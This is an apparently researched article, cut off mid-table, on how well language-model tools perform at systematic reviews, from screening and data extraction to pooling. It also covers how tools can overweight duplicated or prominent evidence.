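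Models can look better when researchers compare them with several experts who worked separately. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) did this with 24 papers on microbes and cancer and judged current models good enough for automated evidence synthesis. It notes that a panel discussion might have reduced the experts' disagreements. A model that falls within the range of individual opinions might still do worse than a panel's agreed view.

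When a model and a review disagree, the reasons matter as much as the answers. In the stroke example, DeepSeek V3 based its doubts on an analysis of patients who had received their treatment as planned. Reviewers usually give such analyses less weight, because patients who stick to a treatment may differ from those who don't. The model gave a defensible answer for a weak reason, and scoring only the answers would not reveal this, even with a perfect answer key.

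Later experiments can settle some of these disagreements, and EDB-Bio imitates this with its hidden results. But its correct answers also depend on cut-offs. A drug effect that falls just short of significance counts as no support for the hypothesis, so a model that gave the hypothesis a high probability would lose marks even if the effect was real.

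## How well do AI-assisted systematic reviews perform from search to pooled result?

In the MedEvidence test, the models started with studies that Cochrane's reviewers had already chosen. A full systematic review also requires searching databases, screening the results and extracting the numbers to pool. Researchers have tested language models on each of these tasks, and a few teams have tested them on most of the sequence.

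### Why a protocol limits the effect of volume

Systematic reviewers write their inclusion rules before they see the search results. *MetaSyn* (Xie, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual format, which specifies the population, the intervention or exposure, the comparison and the outcome. For ibuprofen and depression, the rules might admit any randomised trial that compared the drug with a placebo in adults with depression and measured their symptoms.

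Suppose the search returns 3,000 records. One is a trial with two citations in a journal few people read, and another is an essay on inflammation and mood with 900 citations. The reviewer admits the trial and rejects the essay. The reviewer has to go through every record, so neither citation counts nor the order of the search results matters. The protocol also limits repetition by counting five papers from one trial as one study.

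This defence can't bring in trials that nobody published, and it depends on good screening. Sensitivity is the share of eligible studies that a screener keeps, and specificity is the share of ineligible ones rejected. Suppose 40 studies of equal size are eligible. Half find an effect of 0.40 and half find none, so the average is 0.20. A screener who misses eight studies at random will still get 0.20 on average, with an interval about 12% wider. If the eight missed studies all found no effect, the average rises to 0.25. Sensitivity is 80% in both cases, so readers can't tell from sensitivity alone whether the screening favoured one side.

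Li, He and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automating literature screening and knowledge synthesis with large language models* that human screeners can give more attention to highly cited papers and familiar journals. They searched for papers with data on silicate glass density, which earlier researchers had collected by hand. From one publisher, the earlier collection had 48 papers in seven research fields. A broad search followed by screening with GPT-5.6 Sol found 205 papers in 38 fields.

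Some of that gap has other causes. The earlier researchers had concentrated on selected journals, and a larger collection usually covers more fields. The model also selected which papers contained usable data, so some of the 205 may be mistakes. But the result does illustrate the main advantage of screening with little effort, which is that a reviewer who can screen 15,000 records doesn't need to narrow the search to familiar journals.

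### otto-SR

otto-SR is a system that automates much of this work. Christian Cao, then a medical student at the University of Toronto, and colleagues introduced it in June 2025. The user uploads the records from a database search. As the team explains in otto-SR's *Automating Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, Gemini 2.0 Flash converts the papers to structured text, GPT-4.1 screens them and o3-mini-high extracts the data.

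The latest version of the team's paper, *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, reports tests of three tasks. Graduate-level researchers also did the first two for comparison.

| Task | Material | Reference standard | otto-SR | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Screening | 32,357 citations from 5 reviews | The original reviewers' decisions after full-text screening | Sensitivity 96.7%, specificity 97.9% | Sensitivity 81.7%, specificity 98.1% |
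| Data extraction | 4,495 data points from 495 studies in 7 reviews | The original data, after blinded adjudication | 93.1% correct | 79.7% correct |
| Risk of bias | 345 studies from 12 reviews | The original ratings, after blinded adjudication | Gwet's AC2 of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.74 | Not compared |

At these screening rates, in a review with 60 eligible studies, otto-SR would miss about two and the human team about 11. Otto-SR would wrongly keep slightly more ineligible records, 210 out of every 10,000 compared with the human team's 190.

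The three risk-of-bias figures are for RoB 2, the Newcastle-Ottawa scale (for non-randomised studies) and QUADAS-2 (for studies of diagnostic tests). The 0.98 for RoB 2 is far above the 0.17 to 0.45 that Nyrhi and colleagues found for four models, but as in the earlier tests, a high AC2 doesn't establish that the model can identify unsound trials. The reference standards also differ, because Nyrhi and colleagues used published ratings unchanged, while otto-SR's team had adjudicators settle the correct answers first. Adjudication can remove the original reviewers' mistakes, but if the adjudicators examined only the disagreements, any mistake that the model and the reviewers shared would remain.

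In the last phase, the team used otto-SR to repeat and update the main analyses of 12 Cochrane reviews, starting from 146,276 citations. Otto-SR wrongly excluded a median of zero studies per review and found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews. With the new data, two reviews gained a statistically significant result and one lost its significant result.

Two reviewers checked every discrepancy in this phase, and the new meta-analyses used screening and extraction results that people had verified. The three changes in significance therefore came from a model and human checkers working together. The team has become more cautious in describing this. In the 2025 abstract, they claimed that language models could "autonomously" conduct reviews with "superhuman performance". Cao's May 2026 conference abstract, *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*,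 kept the second phrase. The latest version drops both and mentions the human verification.

The 114 eligible studies also cast doubt on the screening test. If all of them were available when the original authors searched, those authors found only 56%. Yet the test treats such authors' decisions as correct, so it would count an eligible study that they missed and otto-SR found as a mistake by otto-SR. Some of the 50 extra studies may be newer than the original searches, because the team updated the reviews as well as repeating them. But the 2025 abstract described a median of two studies per review as "likely missed by the original authors".

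A small change in the evidence can change whether a pooled result is significant. Suppose a pooled effect is 0.20 with a standard error of 0.105, so its interval runs from −0.006 to 0.406. Adding one small study with the same estimate and a standard error of 0.30 leaves the pooled effect at 0.20 but narrows the interval to 0.006 to 0.394, which makes the result significant. To judge the three changed reviews, a reader would need to know how far the estimates moved and whether the added studies were sound.

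Critics have mostly objected to how much otto-SR leaves out. In a *Nature* report excerpted in *AI Slashes Time to Produce Gold-Standard Medical Reviews* (Price, 2025), Justin Clark of Bond University said the first version "only does two of the big tasks of a review". He said it did not design the review, search for studies, assess risk of bias, analyse the data or write up the results. The team has since added risk-of-bias assessment. Of these tasks, searching most affects the volume of evidence, because an obscure study that the search misses never reaches the screening model. Clark expected tools that add new studies to existing reviews within a couple of years, and fully automated reviews later.

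UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR* reports that the librarian who compiled it could not assess the tool in July 2025 for lack of access. The page still describes the tool as unreleased in 2026.

### Screening by other teams

Other teams have also found that good models miss few eligible studies. Li, He and colleagues tested 11 models on three topics in materials science, with between 200 and 440 hand-labelled records per topic. Seven models, including all five proprietary ones, had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) above 0.90 on every topic, and the best scored 0.96 to 0.98. On the same measure, otto-SR scored 0.97 at screening and its human comparison group scored 0.90. GPT-5.6 Sol could screen 10,000 records in about three and a half minutes for $41, while a person would need about 83 hours.

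Screening performance depends on the model. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* tested three older models on five reviews, two of them published and three of other kinds of study. When screening titles and abstracts, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash kept at least 90% of the eligible studies in every review. Qwen 2.5 saved more work in the best cases but kept only 77% to 89%, so a reviewer who chose it to reduce reading would have lost up to 23% of the eligible studies.

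MetaSyn is a harder test because the system has to find the studies itself. Xie and colleagues collected 422 meta-analyses from Nature Portfolio journals, along with the studies each one included, and built a shared collection of 140,585 articles. Many of the articles are close to a review's topic but ineligible, for example because the comparison group was wrong or the follow-up was too short. A system receives the question and its eligibility criteria, searches the collection, selects articles and writes a report.

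Xie and colleagues conclude that current systems still fall short on several parts of the process. Finding more of the right articles in the first search did not guarantee a better final selection, and the inclusion criteria that models wrote could differ a lot from the experts'. If a model loosens the criteria, articles that merely mention the topic can add to the review's volume, as happened when Codex classed passing mentions of the Spanish plume as substantial.

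The benchmark's scores may be too low, though. In the test set, Xie and colleagues could match only about 68% of the titles in a typical review's list of included studies to articles in the collection. A system would lose marks for selecting an eligible article outside the matched set.

### Extracting the numbers

A tool that extracts 93.1% of data points correctly can still get many studies wrong. To calculate an effect on an outcome such as death, a reviewer needs four numbers, the deaths and total patients in each group. If errors are independent, all four will be right in 0.931⁴, or 75%, of studies. At the human team's rate of 79.7%, all four will be right in only 40%. Errors probably cluster in badly reported papers, so more studies would be error-free than these estimates suggest, but the percentage of correct data points still overstates how reliable either method is.

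Some errors also do much more harm than others. Reviewers often confuse the standard deviation with the standard error, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of patients. In a trial with 100 patients in each group, entering the standard error as the standard deviation makes the trial look ten times as precise as it is. A fixed-effect analysis then gives the trial 100 times its proper weight, which can be enough to decide the pooled result.

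Numbers seem to be harder to extract than text. In *Automating the data extraction process for systematic reviews using GPT-4o and o3*, Kataoka, Takayama and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o's accuracy was 84.4% on one external set of studies and rose to 96.3% after they adjusted their extraction method. They concluded that the system could help a human reviewer extract text but could not yet replace people for numerical data.

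*AUTOFOREST* (Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues, 2026) measured what human checking adds. Its system uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 to extract results, rate risk of bias and draw a forest plot, the standard chart of a meta-analysis. Four clinical experts and four graduate students worked on 32 plots from 18 Cochrane reviews, either by hand or with the system.

| Group | Method | Extraction accuracy | Risk-of-bias accuracy | Minutes per plot |
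| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Students | By hand | 36.9% | 40.0% | 53.8 |
| Students | System alone | 83.3% | 62.5% | not reported |
| Students | System with edits | 86.4% | 65.1% | 26.5 |
| Experts | By hand | 45.8% | 69.4% | 70.4 |
| Experts | System alone | 82.5% | 63.7% | not reported |
| Experts | System with edits | 90.2% | 79.2% | 29.8 |

The students removed only about a fifth of the system's extraction errors, and the experts removed about 44%. Similarly, Li, Chen and colleagues had found that two clinicians left more than half of a model's risk-of-bias errors uncorrected. Expert judgement was most useful in assessing risk of bias, which determines how much a study should count. On that task, the experts working by hand did better than the system alone, and experts working with the system did better than either.

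The developers ran this study themselves, with only eight participants. Experts extracting data by hand were right a surprisingly low 46% of the time, compared with 80% for the people in otto-SR's test. Whether a tool beats human reviewers therefore depends heavily on who the reviewers are and how they work.

### Does AI save time on a whole review?

The time savings are smaller when researchers measure a finished review. otto-SR's team put the work on its 12 Cochrane reviews at two days, compared with about 12 work-years by traditional methods. Leak-Smith's *AI-assisted vs human-only evidence review* describes a comparison of rapid reviews in which the AI-assisted version took 23% less time but was less fluent and needed more revisions.

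Cochrane's editor-in-chief wrote in Nature's *Why AI can't be trusted to write scientific reviews* (2026) that the whole process has so far taken longer with current tools than by hand. Both the tools and their users need long training before the results are reliable, according to the article. This doesn't necessarily conflict with otto-SR's two days, which exclude the time needed to develop the system. A review team using a new tool for the first time also has to learn it, check it and correct it. Repeated use should reduce the time spent learning, but may not reduce the time spent checking.

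The editor-in-chief proposes that developers use AI to build shared, human-verified databases of studies instead of imitating human reviewers one review at a time. For example, a database could hold all the studies on malaria treatments, and separate teams reviewing treatments for children and for adults could both draw on it. This could better protect reviews from being swayed by the volume of evidence, because every team would start from the same complete list. However, any error in the database would spread to every review that used it.

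### How reliable are the evaluations?

Cao also co-wrote *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well* (Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues, 2026), a critical survey of 229 studies that tested language models on 440 review tasks. In 64.8% of the tasks, researchers claimed that the model outperformed a comparator. In 47.5%, they claimed it was ready for practical use, almost always with qualifications.

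The studies seldom reported enough for readers to check these claims. On a scale from 0 to 1, they averaged 0.12 for reporting a protocol and 0.30 for describing the model. Researchers reported locking the test set before tuning their prompts, a basic safeguard, in only one task in 440.

Without a locked test set, a researcher can choose the prompt that happens to suit the test. Suppose 20 prompts each have a true sensitivity of 90%, and the researcher tries them all on a test with 50 eligible studies. If the prompts' errors were independent, the highest score would average about 97%. Real prompts tend to fail on the same studies, so the exaggeration would usually be smaller, but a gap of a few percentage points between two tools could easily arise this way.

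Researchers may have used safeguards that they didn't report. Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues judged the risk to be low in 60.6% of their assessments, so they did not find most of this work unsound. They want better safeguards before reviewers use language models routinely.

Using published reviews as tests creates another risk of leakage, because a tool that can search the web may find the review it is being tested on. *TaxoBench* (2026) checked 504 runs in which seven deep research agents had to gather the literature covered by 72 expert surveys. The agents retrieved the survey itself 119 times, and Qwen's agent accounted for 77 of these. This seems to have helped little, since the weakest agents did it most. Still, any test that asks a web-searching tool to reproduce a published review needs this check.

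### Tools that choose their own sources

Deep research tools plan their own searches to answer a question and stop when they judge they have enough. They normally have no fixed inclusion criteria and no requirement to screen every record. An early result can influence the next query, so the sources they read depend partly on what they found first.

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, measured how the order of search results affects the evidence a model reads. They took 200 questions from a benchmark of systematic reviews, with about 16 candidate studies each, and scored every study from −1 to 1 according to which side it supported and how strongly. Two models then searched for four rounds, reading one study per round. When the researchers changed only the order of the results, from supporting studies first to opposing studies first, the average score of the studies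 read changed by 0.24. The resulting reports could therefore lean in different directions even if every citation in them were accurate.

This was a severe test because the models were small, they read only four studies, and real search engines seldom put all the evidence for one side at the top. But citation counts and publication bias can both skew a ranking toward one side, and a synthesis from a tool that reads the top results will then be skewed the same way.

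Xiao and colleagues also propose a correction, which gives a study more weight if the agent was unlikely to open it. Suppose four studies score 1, 1, −1 and −1, so their average is 0. An agent opens one of them, choosing each supporting study with probability 0.4 and each opposing study with probability 0.1. The expected score of the study it reads is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6. The correction divides each score by the number of studies times the probability of choosing it, so a supporting study counts as 1/(4 × 0.4) = 0.625 and an opposing one as −1/(4 × 0.1) = −2.5. The expected value is then

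0.8 × 0.625 + 0.2 × (−2.5) = 0,

which matches the true average. A single search still gives either 0.625 or −2.5, both far from 0. Xiao and colleagues reduce this instability by predicting the scores of the unread studies and pulling the corrected result towards that prediction. On the 200 questions, their method cut the average error from 0.174 to 0.158 and the effect of the ranking from 0.24 to 0.15. The reductions were larger on a public research agent, at 60% and 87%.

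The method needs a known list of candidate studies and a record of how likely the agent was to choose each one, which users of commercial tools rarely have. If the agent could not have opened some of the studies, the method gives a range instead of a single figure. When 30% of the studies are inaccessible, that range is 0.6 wide on a scale 2 units wide. The method also estimates a plain average in which every study counts equally. An accurate estimate would therefore represent the available studies fairly but ignore their quality, unless someone had set quality weights in advance, which the method allows.

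In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues audited commercial tools as they stood in August 2025. They asked 303 questions, 168 of them about public debates, and used a language model to check each statement in the answers against the listed sources. They counted an answer to a debate question as one-sided if it had no statement supporting one of the sides.

| Tool | Sources per answer | One-sided answers | Statements no listed source supported | Accurate citations |
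| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 18.3 | 54.7% | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 33.2 | 80.1% | 53.6% | 50.3% |
| You.com Deep Research | 57.2 | 63.1% | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 3.6 | 94.8% | 90.2% | 62.1% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 7.7 | 63.1% | 97.5% | 58.0% |

You.com's tool listed three times as many sources as GPT-5's, but the share of unsupported statements in its answers was six times as high.

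There are reasons to be cautious about these figures. The debate questions were leading, such as why alternative energy cannot effectively replace fossil fuels, so a tool that simply answered the question would often look one-sided. The checking model's verdicts correlated with human verdicts at only 0.62, and the model couldn't read about 15% of the web pages, so it may have marked some supported statements as unsupported. The data may also contain mistakes, because the shares of relevant and unsupported statements add up to exactly 100% for GPT-5 Deep Research and two other configurations, even though they have different denominators. The tools have also changed since 2025.

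The two approaches differ most clearly in coverage. The reviews in MetaSyn included an average of 38 studies each, after screening many more. Most of the tools in the DeepTRACE audit listed fewer sources than that, and the sources they listed weren't necessarily eligible. AI tools can also miss articles that require a login, as they did in the Spanish plume test. A systematic reviewer might also lack access to some of these, but would normally record which ones were missing.

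### What review organisations ask of AI users

In November 2025, Cochrane issued a joint position on AI with the Campbell Collaboration (social policy), JBI (health care) and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. Under the statement (Flemyng et al., 2025), review authors are responsible for their review's content, methods and findings, including the decision to use AI. According to Cochrane, they must also report their use of AI openly and ensure that it does not compromise the review's rigour or integrity.

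The position is based on the Responsible AI in Evidence Synthesis (RAISE) recommendations. More than 30 people from different organisations wrote them, according to slides published by the National Academies. The first version appeared in September 2024 as a single paper, and the second appeared in summer 2025 as three papers. The team has updated the second version twice and submitted it to the journal *Research Synthesis Methods*. Flemyng and colleagues tell reviewers to use the latest version because they expect both RAISE and their position to change.

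In March 2026, Cochrane added more practical guidance on how reviewers may use AI at each stage of a review. For example, it accepts tools that suggest extra search terms, but only alongside other ways of developing the search. Cochrane has also condensed the third RAISE paper into a list of points for reviewers to consider when choosing a tool, including ethical and legal ones.

These rules mostly govern responsibility and disclosure, so they can't ensure that a tool treats obscure and famous studies alike. Cochrane's editor-in-chief complains that private companies developed most of the available tools and keep their methods closed, so nobody can examine whether a tool favours trials with good results for one drug company. A review team can still test for such bias without access to the tool's methods, by screening a random sample of the rejected records and comparing the eligible ones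 with those the tool kept.

Cochrane is now running its own comparison. It chose Laser AI and Nested Knowledge from 48 submissions, according to Knowledgespeak's *Cochrane selects Laser AI and Nested Knowledge for evidence synthesis platform study*, and says that taking part is not an endorsement. Further slides from the National Academies describe a plan to assign tools at random in 10 to 15 updates of Cochrane reviews and compare conventional, semi-automated and fully automated work on the same kinds of task. Underperforming tools will drop out and new ones can join. Random assignment should make the comparison fairer than most earlier tests, but with so few reviews, it will probably detect large differences in time and accuracy more easily than a slight tendency to miss obscure studies.

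## How can a tool be built to weigh evidence by quality?

Counting papers is the quickest way to show readers how the evidence divides. Consensus, an AI search engine for research, does this with a chart called the Consensus Meter. A user asks a yes-or-no question, such as whether chess training improves children's school results (an example from SMU Libraries), and the chart shows how the papers divide between the answers. It can reveal a disagreement that a written summary would hide, but it counts papers without weighing their quality.

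The antidepressant trials that Turner and colleagues traced through the US regulator's files make a good test for a tool that weighs evidence by quality. A tool that only counted published papers, even without error, would show 94% in favour of the drugs, although the regulator judged only 51% of the trials positive.

The result also depends on how a display classifies a paper that reports "no significant difference". The three imaginary ibuprofen studies all found a benefit, but only one result was significant. A display that classifies papers by significance would show 33% in favour, while one that classifies them by direction would show 100%.

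Sorting by direction is closer to the method that McKenzie and Brennan accept when studies report too little for a better one. A designer could add McKenzie and Brennan's test of whether the split between directions differs from an even one, but the test works only if each study counts once. In the earlier example of six imaginary studies, all six estimates point the same way, which would happen about 3% of the time if the treatment did nothing. If one of the studies leads to three more papers and the display counts all nine, the figure falls to 0.4%, although nobody has collected new data.

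Consensus offers some help with quality. Users can limit a search to certain study designs, according to Anthropic's *Consensus*, a listing for the tool's connection to Claude. A filter for randomised trials would remove all four of the vitamin D papers described earlier, because they analyse a survey. It would not help with the antidepressant studies, which are all trials. Since early 2025, the meter has also shown the methods, age, journal and impact of the papers behind each answer (Le Roy, 2025, *Consensus.app now has a consensus meter*), but readers still have to do the weighing themselves.

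Other labels describe where a paper appeared. SciScore (2022) ranks thousands of journals on criteria such as blinding and randomisation, and Consensus uses the ranking to flag papers from high-scoring journals, including any unblinded trials they publish. According to a University of Virginia Library guide, Consensus also labels some papers "Highly Cited", with a note that citations do not necessarily make results more valid. But according to UBC Wiki, Consensus ranks its results by citation count, recency and journal impact, so a count of the top results would favour well-known papers.

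### Grouping papers by study

It would be better to count studies than papers. Software can identify which papers report the same trial or dataset, remove repeated passages, and give the model one record per study. That record would still include anything new in the later papers, such as a longer follow-up.

*Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* measured how much the grouping matters to four small open models, using 204 claims and questions with real evidence on both sides. For one side of each, the researchers took 160 words from a single source and presented them as one record or as four. Splitting the text without changing the words or their order raised the probability of the answer it supported by 10 to 33 percentage points, depending on the model and the set of questions. When the researchers instead took 40 words from each of four sources, merging them into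 one record lowered the probability by 9 to 32 points.

Much of this effect may come from layout, since four records need more headings and labels than one. In a stricter test, both versions had six slots with identical labels, and some slots stayed empty. Splits and merges still moved the answers in the same directions, but by only 1 to 13 points, and in 4 of the 16 comparisons the change could have been due to chance.

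The models did not always respond in the expected direction. A further test used invented products. In one version, four texts in different styles all drew on the same marketing brief. In the other, each of the four texts drew on a separate source, such as a laboratory test or service records. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the probability of the answer the texts supported.

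| Model | One brief split into four records | Four sources merged into one record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | +18.5 | +4.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | +9.7 | −5.4 |
| Phi-4-mini | +27.4 | −15.7 |
| Mistral-7B | −4.4 | −3.0 |

The order of the material also has a large effect, which the averages don't show. For Qwen3-8B, merging the four sources lowered the probability by 41 points when the material was in one order and raised it by 50 points when the order was reversed. Developers therefore can't assume that a model will weigh studies properly just because it has been given the right number of records, so it is safer to calculate the weights outside the model.

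Grouping doesn't have to discard information. When a record grew from 40 to 160 words of text from the same source, support for its answer rose by 3 to 30 points. That increase is reasonable if the extra words contain new facts, but it could also let a long-winded paper influence the model more than a concise one.

A tool also has to record which papers belong together, not just the number of groups. Suppose two trials have produced two papers each, and two of the four papers are positive and two are negative. If both positive papers come from the same trial, the trials disagree, but if each trial produced one positive and one negative paper, both have mixed results.

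### Finding the shared source

The researchers supplied the groups in these experiments, but a real tool has to find them, and the text alone is not always enough. For example, two short abstracts that each report that 62 of 120 patients improved might describe one trial, or two trials that happened to have the same result. If the wording would be the same in both cases, a rule that reads only the text must give the same answer in both, so it will be wrong in one of them. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* proves more generally that a text-only rule can always be right only if identical text never comes from different groupings.

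Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, calculates what this uncertainty costs. Two reports say that a claim is true, each report is right 70% of the time, and the claim starts at even odds. If the second report is a copy of the first, the probability that the claim is true is 70%. If the reports are independent, it is

0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 84.5%.

A tool that can't tell these cases apart has to give the same probability in both, so it will be wrong by at least 7 percentage points in one of them.

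Similar wording can help identify reports that share a source, but it can also mislead. Bara tested software that groups reports whose explanations resemble each other. Each set had four reports, which a model had written from either one source document or four. Bara replaced the explanations with stock text in different styles and left the estimates alone. Changing the style changed the number of groups found by 1.4 on average, while going from one source to four changed it by only 0.04. The test was deliberately artificial, and real papers should be easier to group. In the invented-product experiment, a similar method separated the shared brief from the independent sources, while programs that look for near-identical text missed every rewritten version of the brief. Those texts also followed templates, so neither result shows how often the method would work on real papers.

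A tool can check whether papers share data by comparing their trial registration numbers, survey years, hospitals, recruitment dates and numbers of patients, which are often better clues than the papers' style. It also has to group papers separately for each claim, because two papers may share data on one measurement and have independent data on another.

When sources only partly overlap, a tool should discount them instead of merging them. In a position paper summarised in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Rahadi (2026) proposes a system that would estimate which documents derive from which, calculate how many independent sources they amount to, and discount each cluster of copies. Bara describes a related method by Wu (2026), which counts linked sources as the equivalent number of independent ones. As before, somebody has to estimate how strongly the sources'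 errors are correlated.

### Agents that multiply reports

AI tools can also create duplicates. A research system may give one document to several agents, collect their reports, and treat their agreement as confirmation. Bara tested this with a small language model that had to estimate fictional companies' revenue by combining three figures from a memo about each company. Each memo's total differed somewhat from the true revenue.

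Bara combined between 1 and 32 readings of the same memo into a 95% interval, treating them as independent. With one reading, the interval contained the true revenue 94% of the time. With 32 readings, it did so only 26% of the time. All the readings shared the memo's error, and the model also tended to misread a memo in the same way each time. Bara's estimates of these two problems imply a correlation of about 0.81 between readings, so the 32 readings amount to

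32 / (1 + 31 × 0.81) = 1.2

independent ones.

When Bara's calculation allowed for the shared memo, the interval contained the truth 85% to 94% of the time, depending on the number of readings. Also allowing for the repeated misreadings raised this to 94% or 95%. Bara decided to test the second correction after seeing the first fall short, but estimated the correlation from separate data. When 16 readings came from 16 different memos, treating them as independent worked as well as the calculation that tracked their sources.

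Voting among agents does not remove the problem. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents drew on a single shared feed. Acceptance of a rumour stayed above 50% both under majority voting and when a judge model with access to the original material reviewed the reports. The paper recommends recording which pieces of evidence support each conclusion and which connections an agent added. Later agents could then distinguish new support from repetition, and correct conclusions that depend on a false premise.

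### Multipliers for study design

Grouping shows how many studies there are, but not how good they are. One simple way to account for quality is to give each study design a fixed multiplier. *Too much evidence, too little time* (Bâra and Oprea, 2026) does this in SCEPTER, a system that recommends treatments based on a description of a patient. SCEPTER searches PubMed, a database of medical papers, and uses Gemini 3 Flash to extract claims from the abstracts. The model also scores how sound each study's methods appear, from 0 to 1. Code then multiplies the score by 1.00 for a meta-analysis, 0.90 for a randomised trial, 0.70 for a cohort study (which follows groups of people without assigning treatments) and 0.25 for expert opinion.

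Suppose a trial lost a third of its patients and its abstract does not mention this, while a careful cohort study followed nearly everyone. The model's scores in this table are hypothetical.

| Study | Model's score | Multiplier | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flawed trial, judged from its abstract | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.765 |
| Careful cohort study | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.665 |
| Flawed trial, judged from the full paper | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.45 |

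The flawed trial outranks the cohort study until someone reads the full paper. Even a perfect cohort study can't score more than 0.70, so any trial that scores above 0.78 on its abstract will rank above it. GRADE also starts from study design, but its reviewers can then lower the rating of a body of trials to "very low".

The other multipliers can mislead too. A study whose design the model can't classify gets 0.60, so an opinion piece's multiplier more than doubles if the model fails to recognise it as opinion. A meta-analysis keeps its full score even if the trials it pools are poor, and those trials may also appear separately in the search results.

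SCEPTER also brings volume back in. It ranks claims by

0.4 × relevance + 0.4 × quality + 0.2 × support.

Support depends on the number of papers the search keeps for the hypothesis behind a claim. If there are n papers, and k of them are from the last five years, then

support = 1 − 1 / (1 + (n + 1.5k)/10).

A claim supported by two recent papers gets a support score of 0.33, and one supported by 20 gets 0.83. That difference adds 0.10 to the total score, as much as a difference of 0.25 in quality. A claim from a busy field can therefore outrank an equally relevant claim with considerably better evidence.

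SCEPTER makes its final selection differently, but volume still matters. It drops a claim only if another is at least as good on relevance, quality and support, and better on at least one of them. A claim from a less-published hypothesis can't displace one from the most-published hypothesis, so the most-published hypothesis always keeps at least one claim, however weak its studies. SCEPTER also counts votes, reporting the share of claims on the larger side as a consensus score. It labels a recommendation "strong" if at least two trials or meta-analyses support it, whatever their risk of bias.

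Five psychologists rated SCEPTER's recommendations for cases from a student counselling service. They gave the full system 4.9 out of 5 for usefulness and a stripped-down version 2.1. The two versions differed in several ways, including how they filtered papers, so the ratings do not show what the multipliers contributed. Advice can also seem useful even when the studies behind it are weak.

Adding points for quality can cause similar trouble, as Jüni and colleagues found with scoring scales. Zhao, Gu and Fang (2026), in *Brain AI Scientist*, describe a system that ranks brain-imaging studies partly by journal impact factor and by the share of their results that are significant. Two of the 27 studies in its list had equal scores for level and quality of evidence. One received 0.3 points for sample size but none for its journal or significant results, and ranked 22nd. The other received only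 0.075 for sample size but ranked 13th, because its journal and significant results added 0.4.

Giving points for significant results penalises researchers who report null results, which adds to publication bias. One of the system's prompts also describes a diagnosis as more reliable the more papers overlap with it.

### Letting code apply the rules

SCEPTER uses code for the arithmetic, but the calculation starts from a model's overall assessment of each study. EligMeta, the system described in *Eligibility-Aware Evidence Synthesis* (Zhao, Zhang and Xu, 2026), divides the work between model and code more strictly. A language model turns the user's question into written rules, which an expert can edit, and converts each trial's free text into fixed fields, such as the type of cancer. Ordinary code then applies the rules, calculates the weights and pools the results. The system logs every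 decision. The code checks every registered trial against the same rules, so well-known trials get no advantage.

For a question about stomach cancer, EligMeta narrowed 4,044 trials to 39, of which a leading US guideline cites 13. GPT-5.4 with Deep Research found 11 trials, 8 of which the guideline cites. OpenAI's coding agent Codex found 28, including 7 that the guideline cites. Deep Research had the highest share of trials cited in the guideline, 73% compared with 33% for EligMeta, which suggests that Deep Research found mainly prominent trials. Most of EligMeta's other 26 trials were early-phase or had incomplete results.

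This was a single question, and the guideline is not a full list of eligible trials. The filter also may not have worked as intended, because it was supposed to admit only completed trials, but two of the five example trials are listed as still active.

EligMeta's weights reflect how closely a trial's patients match the patients of interest. This corresponds to indirectness in GRADE, but the system does not assess risk of bias. The main example used four trials that compared vomiting in patients given the cancer drug olaparib or a placebo. The target population was the patients in one of these trials, who had pancreatic cancer. The model wrote five penalties for differences from that trial, such as 0.7 points for enrolling only women with ovarian or related cancers. Code added up each trial's penalties and converted them to weights of 0.52 for the pancreatic cancer trial and 0.13 to 0.21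 for the others. It then combined these with the usual statistical weights, and the pooled risk ratio fell from 2.18 to 1.97.

The published interval also narrowed, from 1.71–2.79 to 1.76–2.20, which looks like a mistake. The new weights give more influence to the smallest trial, in which only 27 patients vomited, so the estimate should have become less precise. Applying the standard variance formula to the published patient counts with the new weights gives an interval of roughly 1.5 to 2.6.

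Code applies a wrong formula as consistently as a right one, but readers can check this result because the paper gives the counts and weights. They could not check it if a model had only written "1.97" in a paragraph.

The penalties are also a model's judgments expressed as numbers. The risk ratio is 2.18 with no penalties and 1.32 in the pancreatic cancer trial alone, so harsher or milder penalties could change the result considerably. Zhao, Zhang and Xu recommend trying a range of settings and asking experts to help choose the penalties.

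The same division of labour could work for risk of bias, since enforcing RoB 2's rules improved accuracy in tests by Huang, Tang and colleagues. Code could then also apply a written rule to decide which studies enter the analysis.

### A worked example

The six imaginary studies can show what each safeguard contributes. Five small ones found an effect of 0.50, with a standard error of 0.25, and a large one found 0.05, with a standard error of 0.05. Suppose all six are randomised trials, and three further papers report one small trial's result again. A search now returns nine papers, and a display that counts significant results shows eight for the treatment and one against, or 89% in favour.

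Suppose also that the small trials used the same faulty questionnaire, which gives their errors a correlation of 0.5. The assessors in these trials knew which patients had received the treatment, so the small trials are at high risk of bias. The large trial is at low risk.

Each row of the table adds one safeguard to those above it. The brackets contain 95% intervals.

| Safeguard | Fixed effect | Random effects |
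| --- | --- | --- |
| Extract the numbers and pool all nine papers | 0.16 (0.07 to 0.24) | 0.41 (0.20 to 0.62) |
| Group papers by trial | 0.125 (0.04 to 0.21) | 0.37 (0.11 to 0.63) |
| Multiply weights by study design | No change | No change |
| Allow for the shared questionnaire | 0.08 (−0.02 to 0.17) | 0.30 (−0.02 to 0.63) |
| Apply the risk-of-bias rule | 0.05 (−0.05 to 0.15) | 0.05 or 0.30 |

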